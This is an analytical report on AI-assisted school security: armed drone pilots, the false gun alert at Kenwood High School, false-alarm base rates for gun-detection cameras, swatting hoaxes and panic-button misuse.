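| Boyd Anderson High School, Broward County, Florida | Installation under way in August; the district had not authorised any specific drone capabilities |
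| John Adams Academy, Sterling Ranch, Colorado | Demonstration in August; not confirmed as live |
| Troup County High School, Georgia | 24 drones expected by late October |
| Four other schools in Georgia | Planned |
| Three more school districts in Florida | Planned; the state had funded them but not named them |
| Four schools in Louisiana | Planned under a new state law |
| Boerne school district, Texas | Wanted the drones but was waiting for money in March |

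The Florida installations have run late. The sheriff's office expected work to start in early 2026, and HPPR reported in March that all three schools would be live by the end of that month. WPTV later gave 1 August as the official start of the pilot. According to Police1, officials in Florida and Georgia told USA Today in October that the system was not yet operational in at least five participating schools. Broward's district said that it had not evaluated, endorsed or authorised any specific capability, including pepper spray. Boyd Anderson's drones could therefore be allowed to film but not to spray.

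The Washington Times (2025) had reported a much larger trial, with 500 drones at dozens of schools in four states. This is hard to reconcile with later reports, since HPPR counted only 25 demonstrations across the country by March, and Deltona was the first school to install the system. The larger figure may include short demonstrations or schools that had only shown interest.

At Deltona, 13 boxes hold three drones each, for a total of 39. A company employee told LaGrone that the company had picked a few strategic locations and had not tried to protect the entire school, although the sheriff's office had announced that the drones could reach any point on campus in as little as 15 seconds. The employee's account is probably more reliable, because it describes the boxes as the company installed them.

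Support among parents is mixed. In Colorado, the county backed away from providing $200,000 for John Adams Academy after some parents objected, and the school turned to private money, CBS News reported. A founding board member of the school, whose children will attend, told The Colorado Sun that she wanted everything possible to help save them.

### Demonstrations and drills

Marston says his confidence comes from the company's first school demonstration, in May 2024. Three men from the special forces played the attackers, and he told Government Technology that waves of cheap drones could overwhelm even them. This was a harder test than circling a dummy, because trained men can dodge, hide and fight back. But the company ran the test and judged the result itself, and Marston did not say how many runs, hits or failures there were. The role-players also knew that nobody would be hurt, and there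 was no crowd of children in which the drones could lose track of them.

The most elaborate drill that reporters have described was in January 2026 at Champion High School in Boerne, Texas. Police officers, state troopers and federal officials practised together while the pupils were on holiday. The drones looked for threats, brought medical supplies to actors playing the injured and distracted a pretend gunman. HPPR also reported that a drone could knock a punching dummy to the ground.

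Deltona's demonstration on 1 May was simpler. According to Central Florida Public Media, three drones flew from a box and circled a plastic dummy with their lights flashing, and then an officer tackled the dummy. In August, Volusia deputies practised at the school with the pilots in Austin, mainly to improve communication between the two groups. In October, two drones flew into a room and circled another dummy before an officer entered. These exercises show that the drones can launch, fly indoors and find a target that is easy to see or whose position is known.

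A demonstration on a dummy in an empty corridor does not show how well the drones would work against an attacker who ducks, shoots back or seizes a child, or whether the gel would stop a frightened, determined person from pulling a trigger. It also leaves out the hardest task, picking out one gunman among hundreds of people within seconds. Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant, makes a similar criticism on the website of his company, National School Safety and Security Services. He writes that promotional videos typically show a clearly identifiable attacker in an otherwise empty hallway, while in a real attack pupils, teachers and several emergency services may all be moving through the same space.

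A better test would fill a school with adult volunteers, some of them running and some dressed as plain-clothes officers. The crew would not know in advance who the attacker was, or whether there was one. Independent observers would record how long the crew took, whether it chose the right person and how many others the gel reached. The test would need many runs, because even if the pilots chose correctly in 25 out of 25, their true error rate could still be as high as 11 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

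Nobody has published a test like this. Chris Curran, the University of Florida professor, told Straight Arrow in May that he had talked with the company about an evaluation. He hoped to study the drones' impact and people's perceptions of them by collecting data from teachers and pupils once the drones were in use. Such a study could show whether pupils feel safer or more anxious with the drones overhead, but probably not whether the drones stop gunmen.

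Florida plans to review violent incidents and response times at the schools and to ask parents, pupils and staff whether they feel safer. Shootings are too rare for the incident count to reveal much about them. The United States has roughly 100,000 public schools. If there are 50 shootings a year of the kind Education Week counts, nine average schools would have one between them about every 220 years. The risk is higher at high schools, but not by enough to make the count useful. The response times could be informative if the state measures them in unannounced drills.

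For the same reason, nobody can yet test the company's claim that the drones deter attackers. King argues that school shooters want their attack to go as planned and might give up if they knew that drones would interfere. That is plausible for some, but many mass shooters expect to die, so the prospect of pain or prison may not matter to them. A pupil would also know where the boxes hang and could start the attack somewhere else.

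The best-supported benefit is probably the live video. Drills have shown that the drones can send it to officers outside, and its usefulness doesn't depend on assumptions about how a gunman would behave. Marston told CBS News that officers are shot in about half of mass shootings, which is a good reason to send a drone through a door before an officer. Deltona's resource deputy told LaGrone that the drones would give him "eyes and ears" and help him reach an attacker faster. A drone with a camera and no gel would provide the same benefits with less risk to pupils, but it would do less to stop the gunman before an officer arrived.

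The drones also compete with other uses of a school's money. Marston told CBS News that the service costs about $20,000 a year for an 80,000-square-foot school, less than a security officer. That matches the 25 cents per square foot that Blad reported for schools that buy the equipment first. A school of that size that leases the equipment pays 50 cents per square foot, or $40,000. Trump told Straight Arrow that the lawsuits he sees after shootings mostly allege human failures, such as poor training or gaps in communication, and that people still prop doors open. Fixing these problems costs less and helps in more kinds of emergency, so a school that hasn't fixed them should probably start there.

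### The hazards and the company's replies

Pupils running from the gunman are the people the drones are most likely to hurt by mistake. DroneXL reported that Mithril acknowledges they could be injured inadvertently. Curtis Lavarello, who leads a school security consultancy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a drone might target a fleeing pupil. Marston replies that the people in charge are experienced and can recognise the suspect and tell when he is about to shoot. Their experience should help, but they gained it largely in places where they could see and hear the whole scene. At 50 miles per hour a drone travels 37 feet in half a second, so a pilot who realises late that the figure ahead is a pupil may not be able to turn away in time.

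Locked doors limit the system most in attacks like those that inspired it. At Uvalde, the gunman spent most of the 77 minutes inside two connected classrooms. The drones have metal lances that can break windows, but not those with ballistic film, according to the company's website, which Blad cites. Schools fit this film to keep gunmen out, but it also makes classrooms harder for a drone to enter. Breaking a window could also shower glass on children hiding below it.

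Marston's answer is to have the drones guard the area until an officer opens the door. Despite their limited battery life, Deltona's drones could keep watch for more than two hours if each of the 13 boxes sent its three drones in turn and no other closed doors stood in the way. But guarding the door would not help the children behind it. Several of Deltona's classrooms have boxes inside, which would help if the gunman happened to enter one of those rooms.

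A gunman could also shoot the drones down, as Marston concedes. He told CBS News that a drone is only "a lump of plastic" and that the crew would send the next one. That answers the concern about losing equipment, and Smith's point that Axon's drone would draw fire away from people applies here too. The reply is weaker if the gunman destroys the first three drones quickly, because the next wave has to come from a box further away.

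The crew might mistake an arriving officer for the gunman, particularly one in plain clothes, and the drones might get in officers' way. Mithril's liaisons talk to the officers, and police can follow the live video and the map in an app. The August training was a sensible step for Deltona's own deputies. But off-duty officers and those from neighbouring towns often join the response to a school shooting, and they may have neither the app nor the training. The drones' sirens could also make it harder for officers to hear where the shots are coming from.

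The drones might provoke someone who has not yet fired. A suicidal pupil standing alone with a gun may be willing to talk, so Oborski is right to plan to speak first. But a voice from a machine hovering a few feet away may frighten the pupil, and the procedure that The Washington Times described moves on to sirens and pepper if the pupil does not obey. The crew trains to finish within a minute, whereas a police negotiator might spend hours on such a case. Mithril does not appear to have said publicly how long its crew would keep talking, or whether it would pull the drones back if they were making things worse.

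The video link could also fail. DroneXL questions how reliable the signal would be in steel-framed buildings, and Trump asks what happens if communications or software fail. Marston has described several layers of security against hackers, but these do not help if the signal drops out. The company does not appear to have explained what a drone does when it loses contact with its pilot. A drone that keeps going may hit someone, one that hovers would block the way at about head height, and one that lands could be an obstacle on the floor of a corridor full of running children. Landing at once is probably the least dangerous option in a crowded school, but the drone would have to do so without a pilot, and nobody in Austin could see who was underneath.

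## A false gun alert at Kenwood High School

Software that searches camera footage for guns can raise an alarm before any teacher has seen a gun, but it can also raise false alarms. On 20 October 2025, such a system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a 16-year-old's bag of Doritos for a firearm. Three reviewers looked at the alert and cancelled it within about two minutes. Armed police still arrived 17 minutes later, because the school's principal had reported the same alert, apparently without noticing the cancellation. People made every decision after the software's first detection, but news of the cancellation did not reach the officers who drew their guns.

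### From 7.04 to 7.23 p.m.

Taki Allen was outside the school with three friends after football practice, waiting for a ride home. His coach had given him the Doritos, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, which summarises the lawsuit the four brought in November 2026. The district's gun-detection software, made by Omnilert, flagged the bag as a gun with a confidence rating of 90 per cent. Omnilert's monitoring staff then looked at an image and approved the alert. The company told CBS News that its staff had verified the image and forwarded it "within seconds".

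The state's Inspector General for Education later found that the alert went out at 7.04 p.m. to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the county police. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a police officer who works with the schools reviewed and cancelled the alert between 7.05 and 7.06. The pupils' complaint adds that the three recognised the object as a bag of crisps, and that the system automatically sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert. Under the district's rules, the cancellation should have ended the matter.

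At 7.17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, the police officer assigned to Kenwood. According to the complaint, she sent him a screenshot of Allen holding the bag. School hours were over, so the resource officer called the local precinct. The complaint says police were dispatched at 7.21, and the district says the first officer arrived at 7.23, responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". That description didn't mention that the report came from a camera image, that three people had already rejected the image, or that the alert had been cancelled.

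Allen recalled about eight police cars, while the complaint says at least six. Officers pointed guns at the four teenagers, ordered them to their knees and handcuffed them. In a CNN report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI failures, Allen says he wondered whether he was about to die. The officers found no gun. The complaint says they searched all four teenagers, but CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* says they searched only one.

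The encounter could easily have ended worse. According to the lawsuit, one officer thanked the teenagers for not running, because "that would have been a real problem". Frieda Winfield, the mother of one of them, says in WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* that she believes staying put saved their lives. A boy who sees several strangers with guns coming towards him has good reason to run, and the officers believed one of these boys was armed.

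### How the cancellation got lost

The inspector general's investigators attributed the failure partly to the principal viewing the alert on her phone. According to The Baltimore Banner's report on their findings, she opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. Someone zooming in on a pupil's hand can miss a new text message cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and heard from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

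In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the pupils' lawyer, Lon Engel, makes the harsher claim that the principal overrode the cancellation, and he asks whether she had the authority to do so. But she could have overridden it only if she knew about it, and the complaint, as IBTimes UK summarises it, alleges only that she did not acknowledge the notice. Her own account is not independent evidence either, since she had an obvious interest in giving it. Still, a missed message explains the sequence of events at least as well as a deliberate override.

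It is unclear whether the principal broke a rule. The district said afterwards that principals receive alerts only "for awareness purposes", and that those with concerns should contact the central safety office. But a news report reposted by FOP Lodge 4, a branch of a police union, said that she had followed protocol by telling the resource officer. People disagreed about the protocol even after studying the incident, so the principal could well have been unsure of it that evening, when she was looking at what seemed to be a gun.

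Other people could have stopped the response. One of the three who cancelled the alert was a police officer, and ten people in the police department had received it. Engel asks why none of them told the officers driving to Kenwood. The lawsuit alleges that those officers had the picture but did not review it before they drew their guns. The police department said at the time that the officers had responded proportionately to the information they had. That may be true, but the department already had the information that there was no gun.

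When an alert goes to many people, somebody will see it even if the first person is asleep or driving. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), an interim report by a state agency, calls this redundancy. But each recipient who can call the police can restart a response that someone else has cancelled. Over thousands of alerts, even a very rare mistake will eventually happen. The inspector general therefore recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format.

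WMAR-2 News reported that the investigators also found that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. The district could cancel an alert in Omnilert's system, but not the copy the principal had passed on, which was a picture on police phones.

### Cause, bias and training

The inspector general published the findings in November 2025, after several people complained that the system was ineffective and singled out pupils of colour. The report attributed the false alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and said the software had not identified the crisp bag itself as a threat. Allen was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. He similarly described having two hands on the bag and "one finger out". An Omnilert spokesperson had attributed the alert to lighting on the bag and other image problems. These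 explanations are compatible, because a detector responds to the whole pattern of hand, object and light.

The inspector general's investigators concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias" because the software analyzes only a moving object and does not consider race or gender. But a detector can make more mistakes about some groups without receiving any information about race, for instance if a dark hand and a dark object blend together in poor light. Checking for this would require comparing false alerts per hour of footage for pupils with different skin tones, and no such comparison appears to be public. The finding is evidence against deliberate targeting, but it is little evidence about whether error rates are equal.

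Lamont Davis, Allen's grandfather, still believes that racial bias played a part. He told WMAR-2 News that the system would not flag a white woman walking her dog on the school grounds but might flag a Black person doing the same. The district's thousands of past alerts could help test that suspicion. Davis has also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils. An audit of the software could not settle that question, because it concerns the principal's judgement.

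The district told investigators that it trained principals in person before switching on the system. The investigators could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs, and they found only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. They recommended training senior school staff and the county police twice a year. The Maryland Center for School Safety found that initial training on weapon-detection systems in the state lasted between an hour and a day, so Baltimore County may not be unusual.

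The district agreed to adopt the recommendations. It said it had retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025 and reminded resource officers of the after-hours procedure. It also said the report affirmed its own account. The report did support the district's timeline, but the district's statement did not address the missing training records. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief who had demanded a review, had told The Baltimore Banner that really bad events have "multiple failure points". He commended both agencies for their response.

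At first both the district and Omnilert insisted that the system had worked. The superintendent at the time said it was supposed to signal an alert so that people could take a look. Omnilert was more apologetic in a November 2026 statement, saying that what happened to the four "should not have happened" and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The company also said that its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. The software does seem to have worked as designed, but the design depends on somebody stopping each false alert before it causes harm, and Omnilert's own staff had passed this one on.

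The lawsuit alleges negligence, false arrest and unreasonable search, among other things, and no court has yet ruled on it. Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That goes too far, since there was a protocol and three people followed it. The order the pupils want is more precise. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, says they want the county barred from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Procedures for communicating cancellations would have mattered most at Kenwood.

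Allen went into therapy after the incident and, according to his grandfather, avoided the benches where police had detained him. Engel says the four have flashbacks, nightmares and anxiety. A false alert can therefore do lasting harm to children even when nobody fires a shot.

### How a camera detects a gun

The software takes still pictures, called frames, from each camera's video and passes them through an object detector, a neural network that engineers have trained on many pictures with the guns marked. The detector draws a box around anything that resembles a gun and gives the box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. If the score is above a set threshold, the software sends the picture to a human reviewer. Some systems also require the same object to appear in several frames, which filters out a momentary flicker of light but not a bag that a boy holds in the same way for ten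 seconds.

Omnilert's software searches for people and the objects around them. Baltimore County introduced it in 2023 under a three-year, $2.6 million contract. The district counted more than 7,000 cameras, while the inspector general counted 9,500. These are ordinary security cameras, which schools install to cover as much space as possible, so a gun usually takes up very little of the picture. If a camera records 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view, each metre gets 64 pixels at a distance of 15 metres, and a pistol 18 centimetres long is less than 12 pixels wide. A hand may hide half of those pixels, and both the detector and the reviewer have to judge from the rest.

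A score of 90 per cent is also easy to misunderstand. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) describes the alert as reporting a 90 per cent probability that there was a gun on campus. A detector's score usually measures how closely an object resembles the guns in its training pictures. At best, a score of 90 per cent means that nine in ten objects with that score are guns in a test set where guns are common. The share is far lower in a school, where visible guns are extremely rare. A principal who reads "90 per cent" on her phone can't reasonably be expected to adjust for that difference.

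The threshold sets the balance between missed guns and false alarms. If a designer lowers it, the software reports more guns that are partly hidden, far away or badly lit. But it also reports more phones, umbrellas and crisp bags, because many harmless objects score just below the hard-to-see guns. Raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed guns. Only a better detector or better pictures can reduce both errors at once.

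Omnilert's reason for preferring false alerts to missed guns is sound as long as each false alert does little harm. A missed gunman may kill several children, while a false alert that a reviewer cancels takes a minute of the reviewer's time, so a district could reasonably accept hundreds of false alerts to catch one more gun. The calculation changes when a false alert can bring armed police, and it would change again if the alert could launch a weapon, because a threshold that suits a system for informing people may be much too low for one that uses force.

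### Why most alerts are false

The rarity of visible guns matters more than the quality of the detector. A district with 100,000 pupils and 180 school days has 18 million pupil-days a year. Suppose a pupil has a gun that a camera could see on ten of those pupil-days, and the software detects 90 per cent of these guns and raises one false alert per 100,000 pupil-days. These numbers are illustrative, and the false-alert rate is favourable to the software.

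The software then detects nine guns a year and raises about 180 false alerts, so its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is about 5 per cent. A seller could still truthfully advertise that the system catches nine guns in ten and almost never flags an innocent pupil.

If a human reviewer passes 95 per cent of the true alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones, about 8.6 true and 9 false alerts remain, and the predictive value rises tenfold to about 49 per cent. The police who respond would still meet an innocent pupil about half the time, and the reviewer would reject an alert for a real gun about once every two years.

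Baltimore County's real alerts seem to be less reliable than those in the example. The inspector general found that the system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1 per cent of them required staff to notify the police. WSVN reports that the lawsuit describes more than 99 per cent of the alerts as false positives. The true share could be lower, because an alert about a police officer's own gun would be correct but need no response. Such alerts probably don't account for most of the total, though.

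Engel, a lawyer with an interest in winning the case, has also claimed that the county gets 12 false positives a day. The claim fits the inspector general's figures, because 12 a day over two school years would be about 4,300. The county has roughly 110,000 pupils, close to the number in the example, so the two are easy to compare.

| Case, for ten visible guns a year | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
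|---|---|---|---|
| One false alert per 100,000 pupil-days, no reviewer | 9 | 180 | 5% |
| The same, with a reviewer who passes 5% of false alerts | 8.6 | 9 | 49% |
| The same, with a reviewer who passes 30% of false alerts | 8.6 | 54 | 14% |
| Twelve false alerts a day, no reviewer | 9 | 2,160 | 0.4% |
| Twelve false alerts a day, with a reviewer who passes 5% | 8.6 | 108 | 7% |

At 12 false alerts a day, even the good reviewer would approve more than two in an average school week. Armed police have not surrounded pupils in Baltimore County nearly that often, so its reviewers probably reject well over 95 per cent of false alerts. That is a good record, but the district's safety depends almost entirely on a few people who must check every alert, reject nearly all of them, and still recognise the rare real one.

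The AI Incident Database lists at least one other false Omnilert alert in the county, at Parkville High School, after which staff reportedly moved pupils. The Maryland Center for School Safety stated in December 2025 that none of the systems it discussed identifies weapons with complete accuracy and that a person has to verify every alert, but it gave no error rates. It planned to gather formal evaluations for a final report due on 1 December 2026. Independent measurements are scarce, and no independent body appears to have published rates of both false alerts and missed guns for a camera system in working schools. Such a study would be difficult because nobody knows how many guns the cameras recorded but the software missed.

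Schools may still benefit from these systems. The Baltimore County agencies showed Jones cases in which Omnilert had captured information that helped prevent bad outcomes, though their public statement described none of them. Seven of Maryland's 24 school systems told the state centre that weapon detection had made their schools safer, but their answers covered all kinds of equipment, including metal detectors. The centre found no definitive research showing that these systems reduce incidents.

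### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

The estimate of 49 per cent is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer is as good at rejecting the detector's false alerts as at recognising harmless objects in general. The detector sends only the few pictures in millions that look most like guns, and a person can also mistake a finger along a shiny bag for a barrel. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 30 per cent of the false alerts instead of 5 per cent, the predictive value falls to about 14 per cent.

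The reviewer often sees the same frame that the detector analysed, with the same glare and missing pixels, so the review adds less than a check using another camera would. A label such as "gun, 90 per cent" may also sway the reviewer. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, suggest that time pressure could make this worse.

At Kenwood, people who examined the same event disagreed. Omnilert's monitoring staff approved the image, and the company still maintained that it closely resembled a gun, but three district reviewers rejected it. The principal watched the video, enlarged it and remained worried enough to report it. When police showed Allen the picture, he did not think it looked like a gun at all. "Human review" is therefore too vague to describe a safeguard. A school needs to know who reviews the alerts, what they can see and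 how often they are right.

In a Florida case, both the software and the human reviewers failed. In December 2025, a gun-detection system at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo flagged a pupil carrying a clarinet, The Washington Post and other outlets reported. ZeroEyes, which runs the system, employs trained reviewers, many of them former soldiers and police officers, to check each image before anyone alerts the school. The reviewers approved this one, and the school went into lockdown. Police arrived and found a pupil dressed in a military-style costume for a themed school day. ZeroEyes defended the alert, saying the pupil had held the clarinet like a rifle.

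The defence is understandable, since a reviewer with one picture and a few seconds might well choose to lock down a school rather than risk ignoring a rifle. But the same resemblance misled both the software and the people checking it. Another camera angle or a call to a teacher in the corridor would probably have helped, whereas more reviewers looking at the same picture might not have.

### Guns that the software missed

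A low threshold cannot help when the camera has no clear view of the gun. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, wounded another pupil and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert, but the software did not detect his weapon, as ArcaMax noted in its report on Kenwood. The school district said the gun was not visible enough to the cameras because of where he was. The system later raised an alert when armed officers entered the building.

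Gun-detection software cannot see a gun in a bag or under a coat, and many attackers keep theirs hidden until they begin to shoot. In those cases, the software gives a few seconds' warning at most. It would be more useful against someone who walks across a car park with a rifle, when it might save a minute or more.

Walk-through scanners can find hidden weapons, but they involve the same trade-off between missed weapons and false alarms. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, brought a case against Evolv Technologies, whose scanners use sensors and AI and were installed in more than 800 schools. It accused the company of falsely claiming that the scanners detected all weapons and ignored harmless belongings. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a pupil in October 2022. After the school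 raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50 per cent.

Evolv settled without admitting the allegations. The settlement barred it from making unsupported claims about its scanners and let some schools cancel their contracts. The case concerned Evolv's advertising, so it does not establish how accurate other companies' products are. But it gives schools good reason to ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the same sensitivity setting. Otherwise, a seller could quote the detection rate from a sensitive setting and the false-alarm rate from a less sensitive one.

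### If the alerts had launched a weapon

At Kenwood, a weapon that acted on the first alert would have acted before the reviewers could stop it. They cancelled the alert within two minutes after 7.04, by which time Campus Guardian Angel's 60-second target could already have passed. A drone that met that target and fired by itself could have sprayed a boy holding a bag of crisps, and probably his friends, while three competent people were still looking at his picture. Omnilert's staff would not have prevented this, because they had approved the alert.

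A piloted drone could have led to a better outcome than the real response did. A pilot in Austin is in no danger and can take a few seconds to look at the bag from another side, while an officer who believes a boy has a gun has less time and a much deadlier weapon. But the crew would have started by ordering Allen to drop a gun he did not have. If he had stood up, reached for his phone or raised his hands while still holding the bag, the pilot would have had to decide whether he was refusing the order and whether that justified using pepper gel.

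The cancellation could also have locked the weapon automatically, which is more reliable than sending a text message to 15 phones, so more automation would make the system safer here. But the lock would not have accounted for the principal's report at 7.17. If she had pressed a panic button instead of calling the resource officer, the system would have received what looked like a new alarm from a member of staff, which a crew would probably trust more than a camera. The lock would have to warn the crew that the new alarm might be based on an image that reviewers had already rejected.

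Requiring a person to confirm the gun before the weapon launches would not have protected the pupil with the clarinet in Oviedo, because the reviewers mistakenly confirmed that it was a gun. The pilot would have been the last safeguard, and would have arrived expecting a rifle. A weapon with no pilot would have been cleared to fire on a child in costume once the reviewers approved the alert.

At Antioch, the first error would have kept a drone that relied on the camera from launching during the shooting, so a school would still need panic buttons and people willing to press them. The later alert would have been more dangerous. The software correctly detected guns, but they belonged to responding officers, and a drone that launched at every visible gun would have targeted them.

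## Hoax calls, accidental alarms and hacked security systems

False alarms can come from people as well as from cameras. Hoax callers have sent armed police to hundreds of American schools and universities, and school staff have set off lockdowns by mistake. Hackers have also gained access to live video from schools' security cameras. Any of these could bring an armed drone into a building with no attacker in it. The danger is much smaller if the crew launches the drone only to look, and needs separate evidence before using force.

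### The hoax calls of August 2025

Swatting means reporting a fake emergency to bring armed police, often a SWAT team, to a particular place. Schools were frequent targets in the 2022–23 school year, when a non-profit group recorded 401 false reports by late April, according to Axios' *"Unprecedented" wave of fake threats at schools causes terror* (2023).

A wave of false active-shooter calls hit universities in August 2025 as students returned. The Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports* attributes calls about at least ten universities, made between 21 and 25 August, to an online group called Purgatory. Other counts may include calls from other people. WHYY's *After Villanova shooting hoax, fake reports of active shooters stir fear* (2025) counts at least 12 campuses, and Campus Safety's *Surge in Swatting Incidents* (2025) counts as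 many as 20 by 3 September. The callers often said the gunman was in the library, and several played the sound of gunshots. In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged a juvenile. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal Group "Purgatory"* alleges that the juvenile picked the institutions at random. If this unproven allegation is true, a school can become a target without having any connection to the caller.

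The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025) published a timeline of one of the first hoaxes. At 12.29 p.m. on 21 August a caller told the county's emergency dispatchers that he was in the library, that a white man with an AR-15 rifle was there and that four people had been shot. The dispatcher heard two gunshots. Campus police entered the library at 12.32, and two minutes later the dispatcher heard another shot over the phone. By 12.36 people had reported possible trouble in two more buildings, and officers went to both. The university gave the all-clear at 1.51, 82 minutes after the call.

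The shot at 12.34 might have exposed the hoax, because officers were already in the building where the caller claimed to be. If they heard nothing, the sound probably came from somewhere else. The university does not mention whether anyone asked them if they heard it. A drone crew with a microphone in the library could check for the sound within seconds, which is an advantage of live video and sound.

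Other searches took about as long. Villanova University in Pennsylvania lifted its lockdown after two hours, WHYY reported. At the University of South Carolina, students waited more than 90 minutes while people on social media wrongly identified a student carrying an umbrella as the gunman, according to IBTimes UK's *USC Lockdown Chaos as False Shooter Scare Wrongly Targets 'Umbrella Guy'*. Two students suffered minor injuries as they left the library, the University of South Carolina (2025) said. Police shot no one in these cases, but an officer in Wichita, Kansas, killed a man in 2017 while responding to a hoax call, according to WHYY.

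### How a hoax could reach a drone crew

Campus Guardian Angel's drones respond to alarms from the school's own staff, so a hoax call to the police would not launch them directly. This is a useful barrier, but a hoax can still frighten staff into raising an alarm in good faith.

At the University of Arkansas, a single emergency call about the library led to a campus-wide alert. Dispatchers and campus phone lines then received nearly 350 calls from seven buildings (Hinkel, 2026, *Inaugural UA System Public Safety Conference a Success*). According to Little Rock Public Radio (2025), some of these calls were false reports and others came from worried relatives and friends. Police needed up to two hours to clear the buildings.

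A teacher would probably react similarly. If she heard a lockdown announcement and saw officers with rifles running past, she might well press her panic button, sending the crew in Austin a sincere alarm. She would sound terrified, which the crew takes as a sign that an alarm is genuine. The school's resource officer might also confirm the attack, having just heard about it from a dispatcher. All these reports would come from the same hoax call.

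The number of reports is a poor test of whether a shooting is real. Axios' *School shooter hoaxes will only get worse, experts say* (2025) notes that a real shooting usually produces many calls, while a hoax sometimes produces only one. But the hoax at Arkansas produced hundreds. A better test is whether anyone has seen the gunman or heard the shots firsthand, rather than through an alert.

AI-generated voices are making hoaxes harder to recognise. KBIA's *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* (2026) describes an August 2026 bomb threat against Wheatland Union High School in California, made in an AI-generated voice. In a survey with 766 responses from emergency communications staff, about 14 per cent said hoaxers had targeted them with AI tools. The true share could be higher or lower, since dispatchers cannot reliably tell which voices are artificial. A drone crew that judges an alarm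 partly by the caller's voice has the same problem, although an impostor would also need access to the school's alarm system.

Police responding to a hoax can fire a gun by accident. In May 2023 police searched St John's Prep, a Catholic school in Danvers, Massachusetts, after a false report of a gunman in one of its buildings. NECN reported that a detective's gun went off as he holstered it while leaving a bathroom in that building. The bullet hit the floor beside his foot and hurt nobody, but people who heard the shot called 911, more police arrived and some pupils fled into the woods. McKenna (2023) reported that police received the hoax at about 1.45 p.m. and gave the all-clear at 2.09.

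A drone crew watching Benjamin Hall would have heard gunfire where the caller had said the gunman was, and the armed people they could see would have been police officers. When a gunman is shooting, Campus Guardian Angel's crew immediately uses gel or rams the gunman. An automatic rule allowing force whenever the system detected both a gun and gunfire would have been even worse, because the detective could have met both conditions.

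### Panic buttons

Most panic alarms in schools do not involve a gunman. Centegix, which makes panic-button badges, counted more than 54,000 alerts in Florida schools in one school year, according to WLRN's *Florida's mobile panic button system used 54,000 times* (2026). Pupils' behaviour accounted for 44 per cent of them, drills and tests for 36 per cent, and campus threats for only 1 per cent, or about 540. WLRN's breakdown has no category for accidental presses, so it does not show how common they are.

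The drones in Florida's pilot respond to the same kind of alert. Schools sent more than 19,000 alerts for drills and tests, and an armed system would have to recognise every one as a drill or test. If it treated one in a thousand as real, it would respond to about 19 drills or tests a year across the schools in the count.

The usual way to prevent accidental lockdowns is to make them harder to trigger. On the Centegix badge, three clicks call for help and eight lock down the school, so bumping into a desk should not cause a lockdown. The principal of a Florida charter school testing the badge told WUSF that "you really got to be clicking this thing a while" (*Seminole County school tests wearable panic button for campus emergencies*, 2026). The extra clicks take perhaps two seconds and are probably worth the delay. But they do not help when someone deliberately presses the button for the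 wrong kind of emergency, and a frightened person who means to click three times could easily keep clicking.

On 4 November 2026, a staff member at Gardner Edgerton High School in Kansas activated a safety badge because a pupil was having a medical emergency. The school went into lockdown, and many people believed there was an intruder. *9 minutes of panic* (Mellott, 2026) reported that the district took nine minutes to confirm the medical emergency, check the building and announce that there was no intruder. An armed drone sent to that alarm would have found adults crouching over a child on the floor, which could look like the aftermath of an attack.

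Staff can also misuse the button. In August 2026, police in Louisiana arrested a substitute teacher who, authorities say, triggered false active-shooter alerts at five schools (Miller, 2026, *Substitute teacher arrested after allegedly triggering false active shooter alerts*). In Texas, more than 100 officers responded to a panic alarm at Splendora High School after a teacher said that a pupil slashed her with a razor. The sheriff's office says she wounded herself, and prosecutors have charged her with making a false report (The Blaze, *Teacher said student slashed her with razor and over 100 officers responded*). If the allegation is true, this kind of false alarm is especially dangerous, because a drone crew would have spoken to a bleeding teacher who named her attacker and might have gone after an innocent pupil.

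### The Verkada breach

The FTC alleged that in March 2021 a hacker gained access to more than 150,000 live cameras belonging to customers of Verkada, an American company that sells internet-connected security cameras. Bloomberg Law's *Verkada Settles FTC Probe of Hack Exposing Tesla, Hospitals* (2024) lists schools among the sites, along with hospitals, police departments and prisons. The hacker could also reach other customer information.

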